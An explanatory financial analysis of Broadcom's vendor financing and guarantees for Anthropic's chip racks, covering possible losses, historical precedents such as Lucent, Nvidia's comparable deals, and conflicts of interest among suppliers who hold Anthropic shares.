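Some of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon and Google, which also own shares in it. When they resell Claude to their cloud customers, the money ultimately comes from those customers, but when they buy Claude for their own use, it comes from Anthropic's shareholders. Some start-ups pay for Claude with venture capital, and their spending would fall if investors lost interest in AI. Purchases by shareholders and by these start-ups are real revenue, but relying on them could make Anthropic's revenue less durable.

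Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgage debt before the 2008 financial crisis, raised a related concern about Nvidia in *The Heretic's Guide to AI's Stars Part III* (2026). He argued that demand for Nvidia's products was strong but came from a small number of buyers, and he thought a temporary phase of training and benchmarking was distorting those buyers' own demand. He compared the effect to a bullwhip, in which a small movement at one end becomes a large one at the other. For instance, if an AI company expects to need 10% more computing, it may order 20% more to be safe, and its suppliers may then expand their factories by even more.

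Burry's argument about Nvidia could also apply to TPUs. Anthropic uses them both to train models and to answer customers' requests, and only answering requests directly earns revenue. If training needs fell, Anthropic could move some racks to customer work, provided it had enough customers. Its revenue has grown nearly sixfold since February, so it is hard to attribute most of its need for computing to benchmarks.

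The critics have a much stronger case about the future. At the estimated rent for the June deal, a gigawatt of racks costs Anthropic about $8 billion a year. Renting all 16 gigawatts in Broadcom's plan at that price would cost $128 billion a year, over one and a half times Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of October. Broadcom's forecasts for 2028 therefore include demand that Anthropic cannot yet pay for from its sales. That is normal for a company growing this fast, but critics are right to warn investors against treating the 2028 plan as if customers had already paid for it.

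### Losses that would arrive together

"If Anthropic stumbles, Broadcom loses both the sale and the loan," Ehsan wrote. This is the hardest part of the argument to answer, because a supplier that sells only for cash loses future orders when a large customer fails but does not also have to pay the customer's lenders.

The fact that the notes are unused offers little reassurance, because Anthropic is most likely to issue them when it is short of cash. Broadcom could then begin lending just as Anthropic became a worse risk. Anthropic's IPO money makes this less likely, and unprotected investors would lose their money before Broadcom paid anything on the vehicles. These protections reduce Broadcom's possible loss, but it would still come when Broadcom's sales were falling.

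Robert Leitao, managing partner of Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing. His concern would apply even if the financing were not circular. If outside lenders financed every rack without any guarantee, the industry would still depend heavily on a few customers.

Shareholders reacted mildly at first, with Broadcom's shares falling 2.15% to $343.64 in the session that Ehsan described. A few days later, Sirois (2026) argued in *Here's Why I'm Buying Broadcom* that the decline was an opportunity and that the risk worrying the market was also a reason to buy more. Sirois is betting that Anthropic will succeed, in which case the financing will have helped Broadcom win a very large customer. This is compatible with Ehsan's account, which describes what happens if Anthropic fails.

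### Lucent, Nortel and the telecom crash

The telecom boom of the late 1990s is the usual cautionary example of vendor financing. After Congress opened America's local telephone markets to competition in 1996, dozens of new carriers borrowed heavily to build networks. Lucent, an American equipment maker spun off from AT&T, and its Canadian competitor Nortel lent many of them money to buy equipment.

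By September 2000, Lucent had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of a year's revenue, though customers had drawn only a minority of it. Nortel had promised several billion dollars more. When investors stopped funding the carriers, many failed within about two years. Lucent still had to set aside more than $3 billion for bad debts and customer financing in fiscal years 2001 and 2002. Nortel also lost money on its customers, though much of its $27 billion loss in 2001 came from writing down companies it had bought at high prices.

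Winstar, a wireless carrier, is the clearest example of financing that created sales. In 1998, Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's network. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend more. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could meet its own revenue targets. The court ordered Lucent to return $188 million, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2009.

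*Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025) compares Lucent with Nvidia on their dependence on a few customers, how quickly the equipment lost value, and their cash flow and debt. Broadcom is in a better position than Lucent was on some similar measures and a worse one on others.

| | Lucent around 2000 | Broadcom and Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's commitments | About a quarter of a year's revenue | About 80% of a year's revenue, at the rate forecast for the latest quarter |
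| Customers' finances | Many carriers had heavy debts and little revenue | Anthropic has $81 billion in annualized revenue and raised $117.6 billion in November |
| Use of the equipment | Carriers built far more network capacity than they could sell | Anthropic is paying extra for short-term capacity |
| Life of the assets | Fibre in the ground lasts for decades | AI chips may be out of date within a few years |
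| Number of borrowers | Many, which failed at about the same time | Mainly Anthropic, with OpenAI likely to follow |

The 80% figure for Broadcom combines the $42 billion of notes with up to $72.5 billion of support for the vehicles. Broadcom is unlikely ever to owe both maximums at once, so the figure exaggerates the gap with Lucent. Even so, Broadcom has promised far more relative to its sales than Lucent did.

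The most important difference is that Anthropic already has paying customers on a scale the new carriers never reached. Both booms, however, relied on investors continuing to supply money, which is their most important similarity. The carriers' difficulties became severe when they could no longer borrow, and Lucent's loans were too small to replace that money. Anthropic is well protected against a similar loss of funding for several years, but OpenAI, which still spends about twice its revenue, is much more exposed.

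Later internet companies could use the carriers' idle fibre cheaply after the crash, but TPUs left idle by a crash would lose value the longer they went unused.

Computer leasing in the 1960s is an older and in some ways closer precedent for the vehicles. Independent leasing companies bought IBM's System/360 computers and rented them out for less than IBM charged, counting on the machines to earn rent for many years. After IBM announced the more powerful System/370 in 1970, rents on the older machines fell, and several leasing companies had to write down the machines' value heavily.

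Like those companies, the chip vehicles own equipment that its supplier is already preparing to replace. Their leases are much safer, because Anthropic has promised five years of rent, which should repay nearly the full cost of the equipment. But each vehicle has only one tenant, whereas IBM's customers were a varied group of businesses. Broadcom has also in effect guaranteed the chips' resale value to the vehicles' lenders, which IBM did not do for the leasing companies' lenders.

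### Nvidia's customer financing

Nvidia has used more kinds of customer financing than Broadcom, and for larger sums. It buys stakes in cloud providers and rents their unused computing capacity, trend.at reported. The rentals can be especially circular, because a cloud provider may buy Nvidia's chips and then rent some of them back to Nvidia. Those payments could make the provider's business look healthier than it would with only its other customers.

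| Supplier and customer | What the supplier provides | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI | Investment | $100 billion | Announced in September 2025 |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | Investment | Up to $10 billion | Announced in November 2025, with a portion included in a February 2026 round |
| Nvidia and xAI | Part of the money for a chip vehicle | $1.9 billion | Raised |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | Guarantee | $250 billion | Talks reported by the media |
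| Broadcom and Anthropic | Support for two chip vehicles | Up to about $72.5 billion | Agreed |
| Broadcom and Anthropic | Notes in place of rent | Up to $42 billion | Agreed, with none expected before the IPO |

An investment in a customer is not always circular. Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips, for example, but it can also spend Nvidia's investment on TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Microsoft's investment in Anthropic, announced on the same day as Nvidia's, had a clearer link to sales. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to AllMind. Even so, Microsoft's investment could cover at most a sixth of that spending.

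Nvidia's closest equivalent to Broadcom's June deal is a financing vehicle for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The investment firm Valor Equity Partners set it up in January 2026. According to Futuriom's *Michael Burry Says NVIDIA Is Putting your Pension At Risk* (2026), the vehicle raised $3.5 billion of debt from Apollo and $1.9 billion from Nvidia to finance 100,000 chips for xAI. Nvidia provided about 35% of the money and had it at risk from the start, whereas Broadcom backed its June vehicle with a guarantee.

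Burry objected that much of the xAI deal's risk had moved to an offshore insurer, and that retirees might ultimately bear it. "It is all Fugazi," he wrote on May 31, using slang for "fake", the Miami Herald reported. He complained that tens of billions of dollars of Nvidia's chips could disappear from balance sheets through a long series of transactions. An analyst who posts as OxSammy replied that the warning about retirees was sensationalised and that the structure was standard private credit, meaning lending by investment firms instead of banks.

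Both can be right, because a structure can be common and still make it hard for people to see what risks they bear. Retirees would lose money only if the insurer's losses exceeded the capital it held to protect them, so Burry's conclusion depends on the insurer's finances as much as on xAI's. In the June deal for Anthropic's chips, Broadcom's guarantee further protects insurers.

In August 2026, Nvidia turned to outside money on a much larger scale, announcing financing platforms with six institutions that aim to raise more than $500 billion from third parties (Tuoi Tre News, *Nvidia partners with Wall Street giants to raise $500 billion*, 2026). The six are Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, and Nvidia's shares fell 3% (Dina, *Nvidia lines up Wall Street for a $500bn AI package*, 2026).

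The $500 billion is a target, about five times the amount in Broadcom's two deals for Anthropic. Whether the programme is circular depends on who bears the losses. It is ordinary vendor financing if the institutions lend at their own risk, but it will resemble Broadcom's platform if Nvidia guarantees the loans. The reported talks about a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI suggest that Nvidia is at least willing to consider doing so. That guarantee would be more than three times the size of Broadcom's support for Anthropic's vehicles.

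Apollo and Blackstone are partners in both Nvidia's and Broadcom's programmes. If they became reluctant to lend against AI chips, both chipmakers would lose two of their main sources of outside money at once. They would have to find other lenders, take on more of the risk themselves, or sell fewer chips.

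## What Broadcom stands to lose

If Anthropic pays its rent for the full five years, Broadcom should lose little or nothing. If Anthropic issued all $42 billion of notes and then defaulted in a weak chip market, Broadcom could lose roughly $46 billion to $77 billion, plus some of the cost of parts it had ordered for later racks. Broadcom's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and buying equipment, should be about $48 billion for fiscal 2026. Broadcom could probably survive the loss, which would use up one to two years of that cash.

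### Adding up the promises

| Item | Amount | What would cause a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Up to $42 billion, plus interest | Anthropic fails to repay them |
| June backstop | Up to $29 billion | Anthropic stops paying and the racks sell for too little |
| October support | About $43.5 billion | The equipment is worth too little to repay the senior lenders |
| Unpaid bills, all customers | $13.7 billion on August 2 | Customers fail to pay for what they have received |
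| Orders with suppliers | $128.1 billion on May 3 | Customers no longer want the products, and Broadcom can't use the parts elsewhere |

The first three rows add up to $114.5 billion, but Broadcom is unlikely ever to owe all three maximums at the same time. The June backstop shrinks as Anthropic pays rent, and it should start shrinking before all the October equipment has arrived.

Only the unpaid bills that Anthropic owes count toward the total, and Broadcom does not publish Anthropic's share. That share is probably small for racks that a vehicle buys, because the vehicle pays up front. The unpaid bills equaled about 42 days of sales in August, compared with 44 in May, so customers as a group were not taking longer to pay. On May 3, Broadcom had also recorded $10.4 billion of revenue that it had not yet billed, which it did not break down by customer either.

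Broadcom's orders with suppliers are larger than everything else in the table, but Broadcom gets goods for that money. About $55.2 billion falls due in fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion in fiscal 2028. These sums exclude orders that Broadcom can cancel without penalty and contracts with a year or less to run. The total has probably grown since May, because Broadcom has since added 10 gigawatts for Anthropic to its plans for 2028.

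Broadcom seems to have ordered more than its own forecast requires. In the quarter to May, its semiconductor business spent about 30 cents on production for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, the $345 billion of AI revenue it forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028 would cost about $105 billion to produce, less than it had already ordered. The difference may arise because custom AI chips cost more to make than its other products. Otherwise, the excess orders would add to what Broadcom had left over if a large customer dropped out.

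Adding the supplier orders to the guarantees would count some racks twice. A rack begins as parts on order, and once Anthropic has it, the risk to Broadcom is that Anthropic won't pay the rent or repay a note. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could be left with losses on racks already delivered and unwanted parts for new ones, but not both for the same rack.

### Whether notes and guarantees can cover the same rent

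The filings don't make clear whether Anthropic may use notes to pay rent on racks that a vehicle owns. The answer could change Broadcom's possible loss by more than $20 billion.

Suppose Anthropic can't. The June vehicle needs about $40 billion of rent over five years to repay its lenders. The October vehicle needs about $75 billion if it pays the same interest rates and repays its debt over the same period. Together they need about $115 billion. If Anthropic's $125.2 billion lease covers both vehicles' racks, Anthropic would owe only about $10 billion directly to Broadcom, and the notes could never get near $42 billion.

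If Anthropic can pay that rent with notes, Broadcom would have to pay the vehicle in cash and wait for Anthropic to repay it. Each $1 billion of notes would add $1 billion to what Anthropic owes Broadcom. In the first quarter, it would reduce the debt that Broadcom guarantees by only about $650 million, because some of the rent goes to interest and to lenders without a guarantee. Broadcom's total risk would therefore rise by about $350 million.

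The $125.2 billion may also leave out some of the vehicles' racks. In that case, Anthropic would owe Broadcom more rent directly, and the notes and guarantees could both be large at the same time. Even then, Broadcom could not lose the same dollar of rent twice, because a note covers rent already due and a guarantee protects lenders who were supposed to be repaid from later rent.

### If Anthropic pays throughout

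In the best case, Anthropic pays cash every quarter and never issues a note. The June backstop falls to zero as the vehicle repays its protected debt, and Broadcom keeps the profit on everything it sold.

Even if Anthropic makes every payment, Broadcom could still lose money on the October support if it covers the equipment's value at the end of the leases as well as after a default. If five years of rent repaid all the senior debt, that value would no longer matter to Broadcom. But if 10% of the debt still had to be repaid by selling the equipment, and the equipment proved worthless, Broadcom would owe about $4.4 billion.

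### If Anthropic uses the notes and recovers

In the second case, Anthropic pays its constant rent of $6.26 billion a quarter with notes until it reaches the limit. It settles the resulting debt of about $61.5 billion five years after the first note.

Broadcom could afford to wait. The missing rent is a little under half of the $13.7 billion in free cash flow that Broadcom (2026) reported for the quarter to August. The rest would cover its quarterly dividend of $3.1 billion.

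If Anthropic repaid in cash, Broadcom would make money on the delay in payment. In January, Broadcom issued five-year bonds at an effective rate of 4.41%. If it could borrow $42 billion at that rate while earning 9% from Anthropic, it would gain about $1.9 billion a year, though it would receive no cash from the notes until they mature.

Conversion into shares could leave Broadcom better or worse off than repayment. If the conversion price were $83, the same as the IPO price, the $61.5 billion would become about 741 million shares. If Anthropic could force a conversion when its shares traded at $40, Broadcom would get stock worth $29.6 billion for $42 billion of rent, a loss of $12.4 billion before any interest.

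### If Anthropic defaults when racks are cheap

The third case needs more assumptions:

- Anthropic has issued all $42 billion of notes, and Broadcom eventually recovers a quarter of that sum, including anything from the cash deposit and from racks it owns.
- The June vehicle has received two years of rent and the October vehicle one year, which puts the default around the end of 2028.
- The October support works like the June backstop, and each vehicle's lenders are repaid in equal quarterly amounts over five years.
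- The vehicles sell the racks at once.

| Broadcom's loss | Racks have lost half their value each year | Racks sell for a tenth of their cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion |
| June backstop | $10.3 billion | $15.5 billion |
| October support | $4.3 billion | $29.5 billion |
| Total | $46.1 billion | $76.5 billion |

The resale price affects the October support far more than the June backstop, because the October vehicle has repaid less debt by the time of the default. If the notes could cover only $10 billion of rent, the totals would fall to about $22 billion and $53 billion.

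Broadcom would also have parts on order for racks that Anthropic no longer wanted. If it had $72.9 billion of goods arriving over the following year, as it does for fiscal 2028, and a third were for Anthropic, that would be $24 billion of parts, and losing half their value would add $12 billion to either total. Google might take some of the chips, and Broadcom could put standard memory into other products, but parts specific to TPUs would be harder to use.

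On default, Broadcom would immediately have to pay only the part of this total that comes from the two guarantees, about $15 billion in the milder version and $45 billion in the harsher one. It could reduce that bill by taking over leases instead of selling racks into a bad market. The rest is rent covered by notes, which Broadcom would already have gone without. Some of that rent was profit it had hoped to earn, so it spent less on the racks than the rent owed.

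### Why the losses would come together

A slump in demand for AI could cause Anthropic to default, rack prices to fall very low and new orders to collapse. Estimating each risk separately would make this combined loss look very unlikely. If each event had a 10% chance and the three were unrelated, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. If a slump would cause all of them, the chance would be close to that of the slump.

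The right to convert the notes into Anthropic shares would offer no protection in a slump, since the shares would probably be worth much less too. If Broadcom had guaranteed OpenAI's chips by then, it could face a second set of claims from the same slump.

A failure that affected only Anthropic would be much less dangerous for Broadcom. Broadcom also works with Google, OpenAI and Meta, so customers who left Anthropic for a competitor might still use Broadcom's chips. In this respect Broadcom is better protected than a lender whose only connection to the industry is Anthropic.

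### What Broadcom could absorb

On August 2, Broadcom had $24.0 billion in cash and $59.4 billion of debt. It generated $31.9 billion of free cash flow in the first nine months of the fiscal year. If the final quarter's revenue matches the $34.8 billion forecast, and Broadcom again turns 46% of it into free cash flow, the year's total will be about $48 billion.

Broadcom could pay the smaller guarantee bill from its cash. The larger one, $45 billion, would exceed its cash by $21 billion. A $7.5 billion bank credit line, unused as of May, would reduce the gap to about $13.5 billion, roughly one quarter's free cash flow at the August rate. But cash flow would be lower in a slump, so Broadcom would probably have to borrow. Borrowing the whole $45 billion would raise its debt to about $104 billion.

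Broadcom has been reducing its debt. In the quarter to August, when it took on the June backstop, it repaid $5.6 billion and bought back no shares, after spending $8.45 billion on buybacks in the previous six months. It did not link these decisions to the backstop, but they left it better able to pay a claim.

Broadcom's software business would also help, since it depends much less on AI developers. It earned $5.6 billion in operating profit in the quarter to May, before share-based pay and some other costs. Interest on all of Broadcom's debt was $776 million.

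### How much of the business depends on Anthropic

Broadcom expects AI revenue of about $58 billion in fiscal 2026, $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028. According to trend.at, Anthropic would provide about a third of the 2027 figure, or $38 billion. If Broadcom's other revenue stayed at its August level, Anthropic would account for about 23% of its total revenue that year.

Without Anthropic or a customer to replace it, Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027 would be about $77 billion, still a third more than in 2026. The loss would hurt more in 2028. Anthropic accounts for about half of the gigawatts in customers' plans for 2027 and 2028. If it also accounted for half of the $230 billion in AI revenue in 2028, losing it would leave Broadcom with $115 billion, the same as it expects for 2027.

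Broadcom already relied heavily on a few buyers before these sales began to grow. It estimated that its five largest end customers provided 45% of revenue in the six months to May, up from 40% a year earlier. Sales to one distributor made up 42% of revenue, but the distributor resells to others, so this figure does not show how much any AI company bought.

New customers would take time to fill the gap. Tan said in June that Meta planned to deploy 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028. He said its first order was for 1 gigawatt, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2027. MarketBeat reported that the two unnamed customers had ordered a combined $6 billion of products. That is less than a sixth of what Broadcom expects from Anthropic in 2027 alone.

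### "Rather than providing the direct financing ourselves"

Amie Thuener, Broadcom's finance chief, has said that Broadcom relies on partners to fund the assets "rather than providing the direct financing ourselves". That is hard to reconcile with Broadcom's agreement to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent.

Read most charitably, she was describing the financing platform, where Apollo, Blackstone and other investors do supply the cash. Anthropic had also issued no notes by August 2, and if it does issue any, Broadcom can bring in a partner to take them.

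Her statement therefore fairly describes how investors have paid for the racks so far, but it omits part of what Broadcom has agreed to do. If Anthropic issued a note and no partner took it, Broadcom would be financing Anthropic directly. Guarantees also leave Broadcom with much of a lender's risk, even when someone else provides the money.

### Shares, ratings and interest rates

Shareholders reacted differently to the two deals. Broadcom's shares fell 2.15% after the news of the notes in early October. They rose 4.2% the day after the $63 billion deal, according to a Fortune report cited in AiSeek's *Broadcom Arranges $63 Billion Financing for Anthropic Chip Access* (2026). At the early-October share price, the fall was worth about $36 billion in market value and the rise about $69 billion. The second deal added a larger guarantee than the first, but investors seem to have cared more about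 the sales it would support. Other influential AI stocks also rose that day, so the deal may explain only part of the gain.

Moody's considers Broadcom very strong, but KBRA, a smaller agency, rated Anthropic BB+, the highest grade below investment grade, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). KBRA relied on selected company data. Even after the IPO, investment managers expected a rating of BB, one step lower, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026).

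Companies rated around BB have historically defaulted at a rate of roughly 5% to 10% over five years. Multiplying the losses in the third case by those rates gives an expected loss of about $2 billion to $8 billion. Broadcom could reasonably accept that for a customer expected to bring in $38 billion of revenue in one year. But few companies as young as Anthropic have had commitments this large, so the historical rate is a weak guide, and the expected loss is little help in judging whether Broadcom could cope with the worst outcome.

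Judging by interest rates, lenders value Broadcom's guarantee highly, but less than Broadcom's own debt. Institutions charged the June vehicle 5.75% on debt with Broadcom's protection, while Broadcom's own five-year bonds from January pay 4.3%. Some of the difference may come from changes in market rates between January and June, and the vehicle's debt is probably harder to sell. Lenders without protection charged 8.5%, so Broadcom's guarantee removed most of the extra interest charged for lending to Anthropic.

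### The $370 billion estimate

One estimate of Broadcom's future exposure is $370 billion, more than three times its present maximum. Exposure that large is possible because the platform was designed to enable more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, according to Broadcom (2026). At $25 billion per gigawatt, the middle of Tan's price range, 20 gigawatts would cost $500 billion. Broadcom has supported about 75% of the money in its two deals so far, and the same share of $500 billion would be about $374 billion.

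Other reasonable assumptions give very different estimates. The June deal cost $35 billion for a little over 1 gigawatt, and Broadcom backed 85% of it. Twenty gigawatts on those terms would require about $595 billion of support from Broadcom. At $20 billion per gigawatt and October's 69% backing, that support would be $276 billion.

All three calculations assume that Broadcom backs every gigawatt and that no customer repays anything before the last rack arrives. Repayments would reduce the totals only modestly by the end of 2028, because most of the racks would be less than a year old. If 1 gigawatt arrived in mid-2026, 6.3 in mid-2027 and the rest in mid-2028, lenders would still be owed about 84% of their money, which would reduce the $374 billion figure to about $313 billion.

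The assumption that Broadcom backs everything matters more. Thuener has said that customers will seek money from many sources, and Anthropic could pay for some racks with money from its IPO. If Broadcom supported half of the 20 gigawatts, its exposure at the end of 2028 would be about $156 billion. It would also need lenders to accept its guarantee on such a scale. At $370 billion, it would be guaranteeing more than the $345 billion of AI revenue it forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028 combined, and its credit rating would probably fall long before its guarantees reached that amount.

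The $370 billion is therefore best read as what Broadcom might owe lenders if it financed its whole plan the way it has financed Anthropic's racks so far. Broadcom has signed guarantees for about a fifth of that.

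## Suppliers as lenders and shareholders: conflicts of interest

Broadcom would lose money if Anthropic failed, so it has a reason to help Anthropic succeed. But it also sells the hardware, so it benefits from high prices and from serving whichever customer pays the most. Anthropic said in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles as hardware supplier and financing partner create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power, according to the Reuters story on KSL. It also warned that Broadcom's decisions about pricing and hardware could affect whether Anthropic can get enough capacity.

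Broadcom has also been an Anthropic shareholder since November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) put its purchase at about $1 billion. At $83 a share, that is about 12 million shares, or 0.09% of the company, which is too little to change Broadcom's incentives. If Broadcom raised its prices by 1% on the $38 billion of revenue it may earn from Anthropic in 2027, and Anthropic bore the whole increase, Broadcom would take in another $380 million, while its share of the cost as a part-owner of Anthropic would be less than $350,000.

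### A late delivery, a disputed price and a missed payment

If Broadcom could not finish all the racks it had planned for 2027, its guarantees would give it one reason to make Anthropic wait and another to serve it first. It might prefer to supply Google, which can pay from its own funds. Selling Google $1 billion of hardware adds nothing to Broadcom's guarantees, while selling the same amount for Anthropic's use, financed like the October deal, adds about $690 million. However, Broadcom has also guaranteed debt on Anthropic's earlier racks. Anthropic will find it easier to pay the rent on those if its business keeps growing, and for that it needs the new racks.

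A delay would also reduce how much Anthropic could borrow through the notes. Reuters described what happens if Anthropic defaults but mentioned no penalty for racks that arrive late. The lease could still contain one, since Anthropic redacted parts of its commercial agreements.

In a dispute over price, Broadcom would probably put its interests as a seller first. If it charged 10% more for the equipment in the $63 billion deal, it would receive another $6.3 billion up front. Its guarantee would grow by about $4.4 billion if the lenders kept the same proportions, but it would have to pay only if Anthropic defaulted and the equipment sold badly. Higher rent would make a default somewhat more likely, but that gives Broadcom little reason for restraint while Anthropic has plenty of cash.

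Anthropic has more bargaining power before it signs a lease than afterwards. It can take future orders to Amazon or Nvidia, though it would have to adapt its software. Once it has signed, withholding rent over a disputed bill could count as a default, which might make much of the remaining rent due at once. Other shareholders cannot check whether Broadcom's price is fair, because Anthropic redacted the price per pod.

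If Anthropic missed a payment because it was short of money, Broadcom would have reason as a supplier to wait, to keep a customer that may provide a third of its AI revenue. As a creditor or guarantor, it would also have reason to act quickly, because the racks would be losing value. If $63 billion of equipment lost 35% of its value a year, one of the rates assumed earlier for the June racks, the first three months of waiting would cost about $6.4 billion in resale value, slightly more than a quarter's rent on the whole lease.

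Broadcom's options under the contracts include a claim on Anthropic's cash deposit and, for the June racks, the right to take over the lease. If it took over the lease, the most obvious new user would be Google, so Broadcom could limit its own loss by passing Anthropic's computing capacity to one of Anthropic's competitors.

### Google's funding and its revenue targets

Google agreed in March to provide Anthropic with up to $30 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found that Google had already paid about $10 billion of this for non-voting preferred shares. Anthropic could ask for the other $20 billion until December 2030, subject to revenue targets for the previous 12 months and to conditions in certain computing agreements with third parties. On Zinner's account, only this $20 billion was still conditional, whereas Rijo described the whole $30 billion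 as funding that Google could tie to revenue targets.

Even that commitment has since halved, because Google bought about $10 billion of shares in the November private sale and the purchase counted towards what it had already promised. Anthropic received the money sooner and without meeting the conditions, but it can now ask Google for only $10 billion more.

Google can defer the funding tied to revenue targets, so this money may be delayed when Anthropic is most likely to need it. Anthropic said it had historically exceeded the targets, but it redacted the figures, so outsiders cannot tell how far its revenue would have to fall before it missed one.

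The targets also create a conflict, because Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. If Google won enough of them, Anthropic could miss a target and Google could withhold the $10 billion. But Google would have little reason to compete harder just to save that money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued Google's stake in Anthropic at about $147 billion, so a 7% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Google as much as it saved.

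### Amazon's funding and the 12% cap

Amazon bought about $5 billion of preferred shares in April and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more. According to Zinner, the additional money becomes available $5 billion at a time, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. If the milestones include capacity that Amazon has to deliver, a delay by Amazon would also postpone its own investment.

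Amazon's most valuable claim comes from loans it made in 2023 and 2024. They carry no interest and convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic still owed $6.2 billion on them before the IPO. At maturity, Amazon could recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements, but converting is worth so much more that it would have little reason to do this unless Anthropic's shares lost nearly all their value.

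*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that these were the only convertible notes Anthropic had outstanding at the end of September. Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion, and Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion. The rise in their value produced the $94 billion charge in Anthropic's accounts.

Amazon has not converted all of the notes because its agreement caps its ownership at 12%. It still held 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares after the IPO. The cap probably applies to a larger share count that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are about 10.7% of the roughly 18 billion implied by the $1.5 trillion valuation.

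The cap does little to protect Anthropic from Amazon, because Amazon can waive it. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon chose not to waive it for the IPO. Converting all of Amazon's notes would raise its stake to 23.6%. Google has a similar cap of 14.99%, which it can also waive. If a cap prevents either company from receiving shares for new funding, Anthropic issues that company an interest-free note instead.

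### What the other suppliers hold

Nvidia also bought $10 billion of shares in November, Technopolis News reported. This was in addition to an earlier investment, announced as up to $10 billion. The chipmaker AMD paid $2.5 billion, half of the $5 billion it had agreed to invest as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. With Google's $10 billion and Broadcom's $1 billion, these purchases leave about $2.5 billion of the $26 billion sale for Microsoft, the memory maker Micron and TSMC's investment arm combined. Microsoft had earlier announced an investment of up to $5 billion.

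The table compares what each supplier owns with what Anthropic has agreed to pay it.

| Supplier | Shares, at the $83 IPO price | Anthropic's commitment to it | Further funding it has agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $161 billion, plus unconverted notes | At least $110.0 billion | Up to $15 billion, as capacity milestones are met |
| Google | $147 billion | At least $121.3 billion | Up to $10 billion, with conditions |
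| Nvidia | $10 billion bought in November, plus earlier shares | Not reported | None reported |
| Microsoft | Up to about $2.5 billion bought in November, plus earlier shares | At least $44.9 billion | None reported |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Not reported | Up to $2.5 billion, as its chips arrive |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion | $125.2 billion | Up to $42 billion, for rent only |

Amazon and Google have more to lose as shareholders than they could earn from these contracts, because only part of each payment is profit. If Google overcharged Anthropic by a dollar, it would lose about 13 cents through its shares. Broadcom would lose less than a tenth of a cent if it did the same.

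Amazon and Google have conflicts that Broadcom does not. Both sell competing AI models and resell Claude to their cloud customers for a fee. Sales through cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% in the nine months to September 2026, Lichtenberg reported. Anthropic said this gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". It also warned that they might give priority to their own computing needs, or to those of Anthropic competitors they have invested in.

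Anthropic called the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan opened an inquiry into such investments when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator. She told Axios that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

### How far non-voting shares limit influence

All the shares suppliers bought in November are non-voting Class N stock, as are Amazon's and Google's existing stakes. Class N shares carry the same right to profits as the Class A shares sold to the public.

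Suppliers could not control Anthropic's board even if their shares carried votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a company they own, and the Class A shares together have the other 49.9%. That vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help it balance profit with its public purpose, elects the other four.

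Reuters did not report which class of shares Broadcom's notes would convert into, but the class would make little difference to who controls Anthropic. If Broadcom converted $42 billion of notes into Class A shares at $83, it would have roughly 3% of the general vote, and the founders would keep their majority.

If a supplier sold its Class N shares and they became Class A, the other Class A holders would lose some of their voting power, but the founders would keep their 50.1%.

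Class N shares do not limit the power suppliers have through their contracts, which determine when Anthropic can draw funding and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner, who made this point, added that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Non-voting shares also make the suppliers' interests harder to find. Anthropic's prospectus has sections on its main shareholders and related parties, but it defines both groups by their voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors found that the largest relationships in the document therefore fall outside the sections meant to disclose them. It also compared the prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and data centre hosts. In only four of the 18 relationships it identified, including those with Amazon and Broadcom, did the two sides name each other.

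### Whether the payments limit safety decisions

If Anthropic delayed or withheld a model it considered unsafe, it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft the same minimum payments, which are due "regardless of actual usage".

If a delay reduced sales enough for Anthropic to miss a revenue target, Google could also defer some of its remaining funding. But that funding is at most $10 billion, less than a tenth of the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its November share sales. The fixed payments, about $70 billion in the year to September 2027, give Anthropic a much stronger reason to keep revenue coming in.

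Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic used the filing to play down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded that it would not slow down alone. On his reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wanted the other measures in "Pacing the Frontier", a set of proposals for slowing advanced AI development, to apply to the whole industry.

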